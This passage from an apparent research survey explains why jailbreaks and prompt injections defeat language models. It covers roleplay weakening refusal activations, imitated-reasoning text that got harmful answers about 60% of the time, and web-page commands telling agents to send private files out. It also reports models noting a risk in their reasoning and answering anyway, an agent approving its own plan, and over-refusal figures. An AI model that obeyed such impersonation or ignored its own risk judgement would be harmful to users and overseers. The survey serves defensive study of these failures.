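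The study doesn't establish why the scenario and the closing instructions have more effect together than separately, but there are at least two plausible reasons. First, refusal may depend on a threshold. Suppose a plain request produces a refusal signal of 10, and the model refuses whenever the signal is at least 5. If the scenario and the instructions each remove 4, either one alone leaves 6 and the model still refuses, but both together leave 2 and it answers.

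The two parts may also complement each other, because the task gives the model something definite to write and the scene gives it more reason to treat the request as part of a story or a job. The results offer some support for this. Prompts that combined a scenario with closing instructions were refused at almost the same rate as prompts that combined a persona with a scenario, but they produced harmful answers 15 percentage points more often. With the persona and scenario, a quarter of the responses neither refused nor gave harmful help.

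Adding Qwen3 to the averages gives a similar result. The scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 points when the closing instructions were already present, and the instructions raised it by 53.7 points when the scenario was already present. Adding the persona to both raised the rate by another 12.4 points. With the persona present, the scenario and the instructions together raised the rate by slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, probably because it was already approaching its maximum.

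These figures depend on a model judge, which marked about 16% of the responses as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues recalculated the results as if every uncertain label were wrong in the least favorable way. Adding the scenario to the instructions would still increase harmful answers by at least 9.9 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario would increase them by at least 17.9, but the extra effect of combining the two could disappear. Real errors are unlikely to all fall in the least favorable direction, so the extra effect is probably real, though its size is less certain.

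None of these parts of the roleplay has much effect without the others, so developers who test each part separately can be falsely reassured. This also complicates taxonomies that assign each prompt to one dominant mechanism.

### Restoring the lost signal

If a weakened signal causes the failure, strengthening it should bring refusals back. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by keeping the prompt unchanged and adding r − δ, the difference that roleplay had removed, to the activations at the start of the answer. In the earlier example, r − δ is (4, 0) − (0.4, 0.9) = (3.6, −0.9).

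With the best settings, Llama again refused every request that it had stopped refusing, for all four wrappers and both benchmarks. Gemma again refused 76% to 100% of such requests, and Qwen 2.5 refused 71% to 100%. Qwen3's results depended heavily on the wrapper, with refusals rising by 100 percentage points for one and by 0.2 for another.

This is good evidence that activations at the start of the answer affect refusal, but it overstates how well a repair would work in practice. The researchers used the same requests to compute the direction, choose the settings and measure the results. The best settings also added 1.5 to 3 times the missing difference, which is more than the roleplay had removed. The test included only harmful requests, so it couldn't show whether the model would start refusing harmless ones.

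A related experiment did measure the effect on harmless requests. The researchers calculated how the scenario changed the activations for harmful requests on average, then shifted the activations in the opposite direction for both harmful and harmless requests. When the wrapper had no persona, harmful answers fell by 54.5 points in Llama and 71.7 points in Gemma, but refusals of the harmless counterparts rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

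Llama's results differed sharply between two neighboring layers, which is not visible in the average. At the earlier layer, the edit reduced harmful answers by about 28 points and increased refusals of harmless requests by less than one point. At the next layer, it reduced harmful answers by 81 points but increased refusals of harmless requests by 66.

A more selective edit in Llama seemed to avoid this side effect. It replaced the outputs of three attention heads, small components that combine information from different tokens, with their outputs for the same request without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4. This is probably because each request received its own replacement, so the edit didn't push harmless requests toward refusal along with harmful ones.

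Even this result is tentative. It comes from one model and one wrapper, and most of the requests in the final test had already appeared in earlier analyses. Before any edit, only 14.3% of the harmless requests received useful answers inside the wrapper and 57.4% received repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant ones, so an edit could hardly make the answers much less useful.

The components in these experiments influence refusal, but nobody has yet shown that they carry the harm signal from the request to the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues tested for such a path by changing an earlier component and then restoring a later one to its original state. If the earlier component worked through the later one, restoring the later one should have reduced the effect of the change, but in the main test it made no difference.

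### The separate effect of a persona

Roleplay may do more than weaken the refusal signal. The September 2026 study that found a persona component separate from refusal also tested a system that strengthens the refusal direction in Falcon-Mamba, a model with a different internal design from the transformers behind most chatbots. The system used a classifier to check each prompt for harm and, when it found any, strengthened the refusal direction throughout the answer.

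Attack success fell from 98.0% to 5.0% for prompts that dictated the start of the answer, and from 87.0% to 16.5% for fictional framings. It fell less for persona roleplay, from 81.5% to 30.0%. On Mistral 7B, a transformer, the same kind of intervention didn't reduce the success rate of persona attacks.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* concludes that countering persona attacks takes two directions, while one was enough for the other attacks. The second direction was specific to the attack and didn't generalize. This fits the idea that a persona separately influences the answer in a way that a stronger refusal signal may not outweigh. It also agrees with the Assistant Axis evidence that moving a model back toward its default character reduced harmful answers without always making it refuse.

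Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusals more completely, but they chose the best settings for each wrapper and tested different models. Their wrappers were also professional assignments, whereas the persona attack on Falcon-Mamba asked the model to play an unrestricted character. The assigned role may therefore affect how much of the failure comes from lost refusal and how much from the persona itself.

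### Reasoning that notes the risk

Models that reason before answering offer a different kind of evidence, because people can read some of that reasoning. *Knowing-but-doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) studied roleplay jailbreaks and, according to Chowdhury and colleagues, found that models sometimes acknowledged the safety risk in their reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway.

This is the most visible form of the third explanation, but a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what caused its answer. The model may mention a risk because its training text often includes warnings, just as it may add a disclaimer to an answer about medicine. The activation studies provide separate evidence that also supports the third explanation.

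Chowdhury and colleagues also tested Qwen3 with its reasoning turned on. It gave harmful answers to 91.1% of wrapped AdvBench requests and 87.9% of wrapped HarmBench requests, compared with 97.4% and 87.5% with reasoning off. The harm signal was already weak at the start of the response, before the reasoning began, and the reasoning rarely led the model to refuse.

Reasoning seems to help more when a model hasn't yet recognized what a request means. In the invented-code experiment, writing out the decoded request helped because it let the model detect harm it had missed. When a roleplay states the request openly, there is nothing to decode, and the model fails because it doesn't refuse after detecting the harm.

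### Whether obfuscation prevents detection

Obfuscation could work the same way as roleplay, or it could stop the model from detecting harm. The best direct comparison comes from Chua and colleagues, who measured harmfulness and refusal signals for three kinds of successful jailbreak. One gave the model a persona, one reworded the request, and one hid it in computer code. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, and they report similar patterns for Qwen 2.5 7B.

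| Framing | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The persona result matches the roleplay study. The model's activations contained the harm signal but not the refusal signal. With computer code, both signals were missing, and the prompt looked much like a harmless one. The failure there happens earlier, so limited coverage explains it better than a broken link between harm and refusal.

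The result for rewording is harder to explain because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present before the answer. Either the signal was too weak to matter, or the refusal direction doesn't capture everything that determines whether a model refuses. The 11 refusal directions and the separate effect of a persona make the second possibility more likely.

Harm signals also returned once the model began to answer. The activations came to resemble those of ordinary harmful answers for the persona and the rewording, but recovered only partly for computer code. Chua and colleagues interpret this as the model recognizing harmful content while producing it, too late to change course.

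That interpretation may be too strong. By this stage, the model is processing its own harmful text as well as the prompt, so its activations may only reflect the words it has just written. The researchers also measured each kind of jailbreak at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look as strong as possible. Still, such a signal could help stop an answer partway, even if the prompt gave no warning.

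Requests in lower-resource languages seem to follow the pattern for roleplay more closely than the pattern for computer code. In the studies described earlier, models still represented these requests as harmful but refused them less often. This may be because a model that understands a language reasonably well can recognize a harmful request in it, while a request hidden in code may not look like a request until the model starts working on the code.

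Nobody has compared these disguises using the same requests, models and directions. Such a test would need harmless requests in each disguise. Without them, a weak harm signal could mean either that the disguise hid the harm or that a direction computed from plain English doesn't fit text in another form.

### What could break the link

The third explanation is compatible with the first two because it identifies where refusal fails but not why it fails there. The demands of a roleplay may weaken the refusal signal, as the competing-objectives explanation suggests. Or training may have linked harm to refusal only in the kinds of prompt it included, leaving the link weak in any unfamiliar setting.

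Researchers could separate these causes by training a model to refuse harmful requests in one kind of roleplay, then measuring the signals in both that kind and another. If the training strengthens a general link between the harm and refusal signals, the score at the start of the answer should rise in both. If the model learns only the form of roleplay it was trained on, the score should rise mainly in that form. Chua and colleagues have tried to strengthen the link directly by training models so that the two signals occur together.

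## Fourth explanation: the model mistakes who is speaking, as in prompt injection

A model can also go wrong by mistaking who wrote a piece of text, which the explanations so far assume it gets right. If part of a user's message reads like an instruction from the developer, or like the model's own reasoning, the model may give it more authority than a user has. Something similar happens in prompt injection, such as when a model summarizing a web page follows a command that a stranger hid in the page.

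### Attacks on training and attacks on instructions

In prompt injection, an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. The attacker can type the text into the application (direct injection) or plant it in material the model will read later, such as an email or a web page (indirect injection). Indirect injection is especially dangerous for agents, which are models that use tools for tasks such as sending messages or running code. Damianakis and Psounis cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which text in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data without the recipient clicking anything. They also cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections.

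A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training, so it can succeed even when the model has no other instructions. An injection needs instructions to override, but it may produce something that safety training allows. A single attack can also target safety training and override instructions at the same time.

| Plum cake attack | Jailbreak | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| A user casts a model with no system prompt as the family's cook and gets the recipe | Yes | No |
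| A page of cake reviews hides a command, and a model summarizing the page recommends a rival bakery | No | Yes |
| A bakery tells its chatbot to discuss only opening hours, and a customer's message makes it drop that rule and reveal the family's recipe | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, the model had no instruction for the user to override. In the second, the hidden command overrides the user's request for a fair summary, but recommending a bakery breaks no safety rule. In the third, the customer defeats both the bakery's instruction and the safety training.

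### Competing definitions

Not everyone uses the terms this way. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, objected that people often said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt.

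OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, uses "prompt injection" more broadly than Willison does. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* summarizes the 2025 list, which treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis found that OWASP's 2026 entry and the 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, both cover jailbreaks along with direct and indirect injection. OWASP's 2026 list again ranked prompt injection first, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports, but that category includes attacks that Willison would not call prompt injection.

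Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* reports that its author once considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection but came to see them as distinct. It notes that both can cause the same harms.

Two papers from 2026 try to settle the matter with formal definitions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) starts with the set of objectives that a model is allowed to pursue. A jailbreak is a request for something outside this set, such as a biological weapon. A direct injection is a request for something inside the set that conflicts with higher-priority instructions. The paper's example is a customer who tells a company's chatbot to explain the company's secret pricing method, which an internal auditor might be entitled to hear.

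They define indirect injection as a model following an instruction from a source with no authority, where the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Without the condition about the user's task, ordinary delegation would count as an attack. For example, if a user asks an agent to follow a cake recipe from a website, the agent should obey the page's instruction about oven temperature.

The second condition also allows some security violations. Siu and colleagues describe a recipe page that tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment cards to use. They call this a security violation even though paying serves the user's task. But their formal rule permits an instruction from any source if the action serves the task, so it would allow the page to choose the card.

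Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead classify indirect injection as a failure to check the source of a command, and both direct injection and jailbreaking as failures to keep to permitted tasks. They group the last two together because in both cases the user is a legitimate speaker who asks for something the model should decline. If so, a model that always identified the speaker correctly could still comply with many jailbreaks.

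### The instruction hierarchy

Developers try to prevent injections by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which developers' instructions outrank users' messages and retrieved text has no authority to command. Damianakis and Psounis combined the documents of several companies into one ranking, simplified here:

| Authority | Where the text or rule comes from | Plum cake example |
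|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Safety rules set in training | Never reveal the family's recipe |
| Full | The model provider's system prompt | Answer in the user's language |
| High | The developer of the application | Discuss only the bakery's opening hours |
| Medium | The user | A customer's question |
| None | Web pages, documents, tool results and text quoted in a user's message | A page of cake reviews |

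An injection breaks this order somewhere below the top row, while a jailbreak targets the top row itself. Training stores the top row's rules in the model's parameters, so unlike the instructions in the other rows, they needn't appear in the prompt. When a user jailbreaks a model that has no system prompt, the text may contain no competing instruction for the model to rank.

The ranking is a summary, not an industry standard. Companies disagree, for instance, about whether to give a model's own earlier messages and private reasoning a little formal authority or none. In practice, that reasoning can have a lot of influence.

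### Speaker labels in a single stream of text

To follow the hierarchy, a model must identify where each passage came from. A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), this sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any web pages the model has fetched, and the model's own earlier answers and reasoning. Software inserts labels to mark the source of each part.

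Researchers call the labeled parts "roles", meaning positions such as developer, user and tool. "Speaker label" is a clearer name because these roles are unrelated to the characters in a roleplay.

The labels began as a formatting trick. In 2020, people got better answers from GPT-3, a base model, by writing the prompt as a script with a name before each line. This worked because the model had seen dialogues during pretraining. OpenAI turned the convention into fixed labels for ChatGPT in 2022, and developers later added labels for tool results and private reasoning.

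Users of commercial services generally can't insert a real label, because the software converts any label they type into ordinary characters. This prevents forgery, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will rely on the labels. The model receives a label as more text and has to learn from training how it should affect everything that follows. In most training conversations, the writing style matches the label, since users ask questions and the model's reasoning reads like someone working through a problem. A model could therefore learn to recognize speakers by style and make few mistakes until someone imitates another speaker.

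### The same passage under five labels

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests whether models do this.

The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates which label a token is under. For training data, they took passages from ordinary web pages and placed each one, word for word, under five labels: system prompt, user, reasoning, answer and tool result. Because the words were the same under every label, the probe could learn only how the labels affected the activations. If they had trained it on real conversations, it could have learned each speaker's style instead.

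They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the answers. The average for the reasoning was still 83% when they removed every label and 85% when they put the whole conversation under the user label. In the latter case, the probe gave the reasoning only a 2% probability of being the user's text.

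The result held for other speakers and models. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and relabeled the users' messages as tool results, which is how a command hidden in a web page would reach an agent. A model that relied on labels should have represented these messages as tool results. In four open models, the probe gave them a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and at most 20% of being tool results.

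Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. They conclude that a model has one internal signal for both "labeled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning", and that style affects this signal more than the label does. The first part is well supported, because a probe trained only on labels wouldn't otherwise respond so strongly to style. It is less clear that the model no longer represents the true label. Its activations might also record that label in a way this probe doesn't detect, since the probe's training examples never paired a label with a conflicting style. Training a second probe on such examples could test this.

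### A test with imitated reasoning

If models recognize their own reasoning by its style, they should also trust text from someone else that imitates that style. Ye and colleagues tested this in late 2025 on six OpenAI models, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They added a passage in the style of the model's private reasoning to each request. The passage was in the user's message, so it was correctly labeled as the user's text.

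The models gave harmful answers about 60% of the time on average. The rates were above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models. For plain requests and standard jailbreaks, the rates were 0% to 4%, though the jailbreak figures came from OpenAI's own documents rather than a matching experiment.

Two further tests make it unlikely that imitated reasoning worked simply because it gave the model an argument for answering. In one, passages with absurd arguments succeeded 60% of the time and passages with plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. In the other, a separate model reworded the passages to keep their arguments but remove the characteristic style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

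Rewording also lowered the probe's estimate of the probability that the imitations were reasoning, from 79% to 29%. Its estimate for the models' real reasoning was 68%. Across all 626 attempts, those in the group with the lowest estimates succeeded 9% of the time, and those in the group with the highest succeeded 90% of the time. This difference probably repeats much of the previous result, because half the attempts had the style and half didn't.

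### Commands hidden in a web page

A second experiment avoids that problem by keeping the attacker's command the same. An agent had to summarize a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The researchers surrounded the command with 212 different pieces of text, some of which claimed that it came from the user. They measured how strongly the model represented the command itself as user text.

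In 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest readings to 70% in the group with the highest. Claims that the user was speaking produced all of the top 5% of readings, though they made up only 24% of the 212 variations. A claim in plain words therefore moved the model's activations in the same direction as a real label. Higher readings also predicted more success among variations that claimed the same speaker, so the claim alone doesn't explain the pattern.

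This is strong evidence that the readings predict failure before the model has written anything. It is weaker evidence that the confusion causes the failure, because the surrounding text could have made the agent more obedient in other ways. A more direct test would keep the text the same, shift only the hidden command's activations toward "user" or "tool", and check whether the agent's behavior changed. Studies of refusal directions have used this method.

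Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. According to Ye and colleagues, Claude sometimes writes something that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as if the user had written it. An agent that needs a person's permission to act could therefore end up approving its own plan.

The probe results come from open models with about 20 to 120 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models of mid-2026 mostly resisted imitated reasoning, but they seemed to do this by discounting any text that sounded like reasoning, including their own. If a model no longer reliably acts on its own reasoning, people who read that reasoning will learn less about what the model will do.

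### Which jailbreaks role confusion covers

Ye and colleagues limit their theory to jailbreaks that impersonate a speaker with more authority. These include user messages that imitate a system prompt, fake earlier turns in which the assistant complied, and text that imitates the model's reasoning. In the plum cake case, a customer might format part of a message to look like a new instruction from the bakery.

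The theory doesn't explain cases where a user casts the model as the family's cook. The model can correctly attribute every word to the user and still play the cook, because users are allowed to ask for scenes. Putting a request in verse, a rare language or code doesn't change the speaker either, and flattery comes openly from the user.

If a model always knew who wrote each passage, imitated reasoning would lose its special authority, and most commands hidden in web pages would fail as long as the model also respected the hierarchy. The cook, the poem and the coded request could still work as well as before.

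Claims of authority in ordinary prose are harder to classify. If a user says they work for the model's developer, the model may represent the message as coming from a source with more authority than the real one, as it did with hidden commands written as if the user had sent them. Or it may attribute the message to the user and accept the claim, which would make this a case of persuasion. The two possibilities call for different remedies, and we can't tell from the prompt's wording which is right.

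Attacks that depend on false authority may also be a small part of what people try by hand. In the Rome challenge, privilege escalation, the closest of the seven attack families, was the least common. Including the invented turns in the data poisoning family would add some cases, but most of the students' attempts relied on other techniques.

### Six mechanisms in PIAtlas

Prompt injections use more than impersonation. PIAtlas, a taxonomy Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, classifies injections by how attackers construct the text, not by what the attacker wants, where the text appears or how the attacker found it. Its categories come from six parts of an injection that someone can change while keeping the request the same. Each part corresponds to a decision the model makes about an instruction, such as who sent it or whether there is a good reason to comply. They describe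 this as a simplified account of the model's behavior, not of its internal design.

The researchers gathered 444,498 distinct attack texts from 20 public datasets and labeled 8,663 of them. The labeled texts include 4,663 from 13 benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defenses. The table shows how often each mechanism appeared. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one text can use several mechanisms.

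| Mechanism | What the attacker changes | Hidden command to recommend a rival bakery | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | States the command plainly | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Imitates a message from the bakery's software | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read it | Uses another language | 5% | 69% |
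| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claims that the owner approved it | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Casts the model as the rival's salesperson | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Dictates how the summary must begin | 8% | 12% |

In the taxonomy, personas fall under scenario framing, while codes, translations and rewording fall under obfuscation. Imitated reasoning is a kind of structural spoofing, the mechanism closest to role confusion. Roleplay and obfuscation therefore occur in injections as well as jailbreaks, but they have their own places in the taxonomy and aren't just ways of impersonating someone.

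The difference between the last two columns partly reflects the competition's design. Its defenses included classifiers that screened for suspicious text, which gave people a reason to disguise their commands. A persona may also be less useful for getting an email assistant to take a single action than for getting a chatbot to write a long harmful answer. The percentages count attempts whether or not they succeeded, and only about 2% of distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject achieved their objective.

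Damianakis and Psounis checked their categories more thoroughly than many earlier taxonomists. A model assigned the labels and quoted the words that justified each one. One of the researchers then labeled 300 texts without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels matched closely, with a score of 0.97 out of 1 for the six mechanisms. Because only one person labeled the texts, the comparison can't show whether other people would agree.

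The six mechanisms may not match anything inside a model. PIAtlas classifies a false label as structural spoofing but the same claim in prose as social engineering. Ye and colleagues found that claims in prose and real labels moved activations in the same direction, which suggests that models may not treat the two so differently. Damianakis and Psounis say they would merge two categories if models handled both in one decision, so further probe experiments could lead them to merge these two.

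### Shortcuts in learning who is speaking

Training on the instruction hierarchy is meant to teach a model to use the labels that mark who is speaking. But Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that hostile instructions usually appear only in the user's part of the training prompts. A model could therefore learn the easier task of ignoring sentences that look like attacks, without learning anything about who wrote them.

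They tested this with a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained on the hierarchy. Each system prompt gave the model a job, such as providing general financial tips, and told it to decline certain requests. They then added a sentence canceling those limits, which came either from the user, who had no right to cancel them, or from the developer, who did.

| Model | Refusals when the user cancels the limits | Refusals when the developer cancels them |
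|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
| After hierarchy training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The trained model refused almost every time, regardless of who was speaking, while the original model's responses depended more on the speaker. A benchmark that put the hostile sentence only in the user's message would have given the trained model a nearly perfect score. But this result comes from one older model, and real system prompts rarely set a limit and then immediately cancel it.

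To look for the shortcuts, Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each, the system prompt set a task, such as checking grammar, and the user's text could be read either as material for the task or as a new instruction. The correct response always treated it as material. On four sets of attacks against a password checker, the model responded correctly 0% to 10% of the time before this training and 33% to 90% of the time afterward.

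But when the researchers swapped the system and user text, the model's answers barely changed. It had learned to carry out certain kinds of task wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data removed much of this problem and raised the scores to between 72% and 96%.

The model relied on a second shortcut, following whatever came nearest the start of the prompt. In one test, it handled every attack correctly, but its accuracy fell below 50% when the researchers put a few general sentences before the main instruction. The model also became less likely to follow the instruction when they used blank tokens to move it further from the start, or changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. A bakery that opened its system prompt with a page of company history could therefore weaken its own rule about recipes.

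Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with their probe. The further a token was from the start of the prompt, the less strongly the model represented it as part of the system prompt, and inserting more system labels did not change this. The agreement is useful because the two teams used different models and methods.

Wang and colleagues tried to make the difference between speakers easier to learn by leaving a large gap between the position numbers of the system prompt and those of the user's text. For Llama, without the swapped examples, this raised the rate of correct responses from 33% to 62% on one set of attacks and from 33% to 37% on another, but the rate fell from 90% to 85% on a third. The change had little effect on ordinary tasks.

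### Whether the attacks have a common cause

These shortcuts are a form of limited coverage, because the training examples included too few combinations of speaker and content. For jailbreaks that imitate a speaker, the first and fourth explanations may therefore describe two stages of one failure, in which narrow training leads the model to mistake who is speaking.

The role confusion explanation also resembles the view of a model as a mixture of characters, since in both the model infers a speaker from the style of the text. But roleplay affects which character the model replies as, while role confusion affects which speaker it attributes the text it has already read to, so a model could make either mistake without the other.

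A rival explanation for many injections is that the model identifies the speaker correctly but gives the wrong speaker priority. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the failure as the model giving too much weight to a user's request that conflicts with the system prompt. The model's answer looks the same in either case. The probe results favor confusion for text that imitates another speaker, but misplaced priority better explains why an ordinary user request succeeds, since it doesn't imitate anyone.

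Training results offer some support for a shared weakness. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that training GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions also made it more resistant to prompt injection and better at following safety rules. However, the safety improvement came when a system prompt spelled out those rules, which gave the model a written instruction to rank above the user's request. It would have no such instruction if the rules existed only in its training. The result therefore shows that a developer can turn some jailbreaks into conflicts the instruction hierarchy covers, but not that all jailbreaks come from confusion about authority.

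Ye and colleagues leave open whether their theory extends to other attacks. Researchers could test this by comparing the probe's readings for the same harmful requests written plainly, as roleplay, as verse and with an imitated speaker. If confusion about the speaker is a common cause, roleplay and verse should also shift the readings for the user's text toward those for the system prompt or the model's reasoning, and the prompts with the largest shifts should succeed most often. If the readings stay the same while harmful answers increase, those framings must work in another way.

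Even if a model read the labels perfectly, it could identify only the account or channel a message came from. Siu and colleagues make a similar point about the content of commands. One of them examined all 45 injection tasks in two agent benchmarks, including money transfers and changes to project ownership, and constructed a plausible situation for each in which a real user would want the same thing done. For agents, the source of a command can often distinguish a user's request from an injected one. But in a chat, the novelist and the person who wants a harmful recipe are both genuine users, so their messages carry the same label.

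## Fifth explanation: the text does not show what the user intends

Some framed requests are hard because the right response depends on facts missing from the prompt. A nurse, security tester or novelist may send the same words as an attacker. Suppose the plum cake family lets archivists see its recipe. If a real archivist and an impostor send identical messages, the model must help both or refuse both. Broader refusal training wouldn't solve this, nor would a stronger harm signal or a perfect reading of the speaker labels.

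### How much a suspicious cue reveals

A framing is evidence about the person who uses it, and Bayes' rule shows how much to infer from it. Suppose 100,000 people send a model the same kind of framed request, and 100 of them are malicious and 99,900 are honest. Suppose also that a suspicious cue, such as asking for exact quantities in a short story, appears in 50% of the malicious requests and 5% of the honest ones. The cue then appears in 50 malicious requests and 4,995 honest ones, so a request with the cue has about a 1% chance of being malicious, even though the cue is ten times as common among malicious requests.

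A model that refused every request with this cue would turn away about 100 honest people for each attacker it stopped, and it would still miss half of the attackers.

Several cues together can be much stronger evidence than one. Three independent cues of the same strength would raise the chance to about 50%. But cues in a single message are rarely independent, since a writer who wants realistic quantities probably also wants realistic equipment.

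The starting rate matters just as much, and 1 in 1,000 is only an example. The share of malicious senders could be far higher for requests built around a persona whose only purpose is to remove the model's rules. Few honest people have any use for such a persona, whereas many ask for crime scenes.

Malicious users can also fake the cues that suggest innocence. Suppose 40% of honest users mention a relevant job and only 4% of malicious ones do. Mentioning the job then lowers the chance that a user is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. If malicious users learn that the claim works and 80% of them start making it, the same words instead raise the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000.

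### Weighing the harm against the usefulness

Even a correct probability doesn't settle whether to answer. Let p be the chance that the sender is malicious, b the benefit of answering an honest sender, and h the harm of answering a malicious one. Answering does more good than harm on average when

(1 − p) × b > p × h

This is the same as requiring p to be less than b / (b + h). The harm should include only what the answer adds, so it may be very small for an answer that repeats a common library book. The ratios below are invented.

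| Request | Harm compared with benefit | Answer if the chance of malice is below |
|---|---|---|
| The family's cake recipe, for an archivist | 10 times | 9% |
| A weakness in a common type of lock | 200 times | 0.5% |
| A weapon that could kill thousands | 10 million times | 1 in 10 million |

If the chance of malice is 0.1%, the model should answer the archivist and describe the lock's weakness. If a cue raises the chance to 1%, the model should still answer the archivist but refuse to describe the weakness. It should refuse to help with the weapon in either case. Evidence about intent therefore changes the decision only for requests of intermediate severity, where the chance of malice is close to the threshold.

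The model can also change b and h by choosing what to include. A novelist writing about a poisoning usually needs the fear and the suspicion but not a working dose, so the model can write the scene without the chemistry. OpenAI's change from grading refusals to grading the content of answers encourages responses like this. Such responses help much less when the honest user needs the dangerous detail itself, as a security tester often does.

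### Two kinds of benign lookalike

Treating too many honest people as attackers leads to over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) notes that strengthening safety training against harmful prompts can also make a model refuse harmless questions much more often, such as when a programmer asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

That programmer's request looks dangerous only to a careless reader. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) introduces FakeHarm, a training set of benign prompts that contain alarming words or topics. Its 18 types of prompt include figures of speech, fiction, professional questions, history and satire. The researchers removed any prompt that a separate safety model judged harmful, which makes the labels more reliable but probably also removes many of the prompts whose purpose is unclear. Training on FakeHarm can teach a model to read more carefully,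 but careful reading can't show whether a user who claims to be an archivist is telling the truth.

A defense can increase over-refusal without affecting ordinary tasks. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Without an added defense, the models refused 12.22% of benign lookalikes from XSTest. Two existing defenses, Self-Reminder and RPO, raised this to 20.56% and 28.33% respectively. With either defense, the models still refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. With the paper's own detector, which combines signals from the prompt and the developing response, the models refused 15.56% of the lookalikes.

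Commercial models can do better, at least on their developers' tests. Claude Fable 5.1 refused almost no benign requests in Anthropic's test, though that test used different prompts from XSTest. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, warns that measured over-refusal depends heavily on the benchmark, the judge and the mix of prompts.

Benign prompts that resemble harmful ones are also harder to tell apart from them inside a model. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tries to detect jailbreaks from changes in entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. The method separated harmful prompts from routine requests better than from the benign prompts in JailbreakBench, a benchmark that includes many sensitive topics. The paper attributes one overlap to a fictional framing that "does not remove the underlying harmful intent", although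 JailbreakBench labels the prompts in this set benign. If researchers can disagree about whether a prompt is harmful, a model trained on either label will make mistakes when judged by the other.

### Camouflaged engineering tasks

Some harmful requests have no obvious framing because they look like ordinary professional work. In *Behind the Mask*, Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2025) collected 400 harmful prompts of this kind and 100 benign ones. The harmful prompts are design tasks in seven technical areas, such as robotics and electrical systems, and their specifications imply the danger. The researchers gave them to three small open models and had GPT-4o judge the responses.

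They report full compliance with 94.25% of the harmful prompts and full refusal of the other 5.75%. The models also complied with every benign prompt. This seems to show that the models couldn't recognize the danger, but all three had identical compliance results, which is unlikely for models from different developers and may mean that the scores reflect the judge or the scoring method. Many of the responses to harmful prompts may also have been less dangerous than "full compliance" suggests, since they averaged about 9 on a separate scale from 0 to 20, where 20 means no potential for harm.

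The benign prompts are also much simpler than the harmful ones; one asks for a children's-style story about a robot and a gardener. A model could separate the two sets by technical difficulty alone, so the dataset can't show whether the model can tell a dangerous engineering task from an equally complicated safe one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the difference in complexity, though they raise it as a problem for their quality scores.

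Some of the "harmful" labels are debatable. One prompt is about a fast drone made from light, common materials, which the researchers count as harmful because it might crash into people or carry a weapon. A student, a rescue service and an attacker could all want that design. Other prompts describe something much closer to a weapon, and answering those is harder to justify.

A better test would match each dangerous task with a legitimate one from the same field and ask human experts to tell them apart from the text alone. If the experts did well and the model did badly, the model would need better training. If the experts also did little better than chance, the prompts wouldn't contain enough information for any reader to tell the tasks apart.

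### Why a filter cannot judge every text by its meaning

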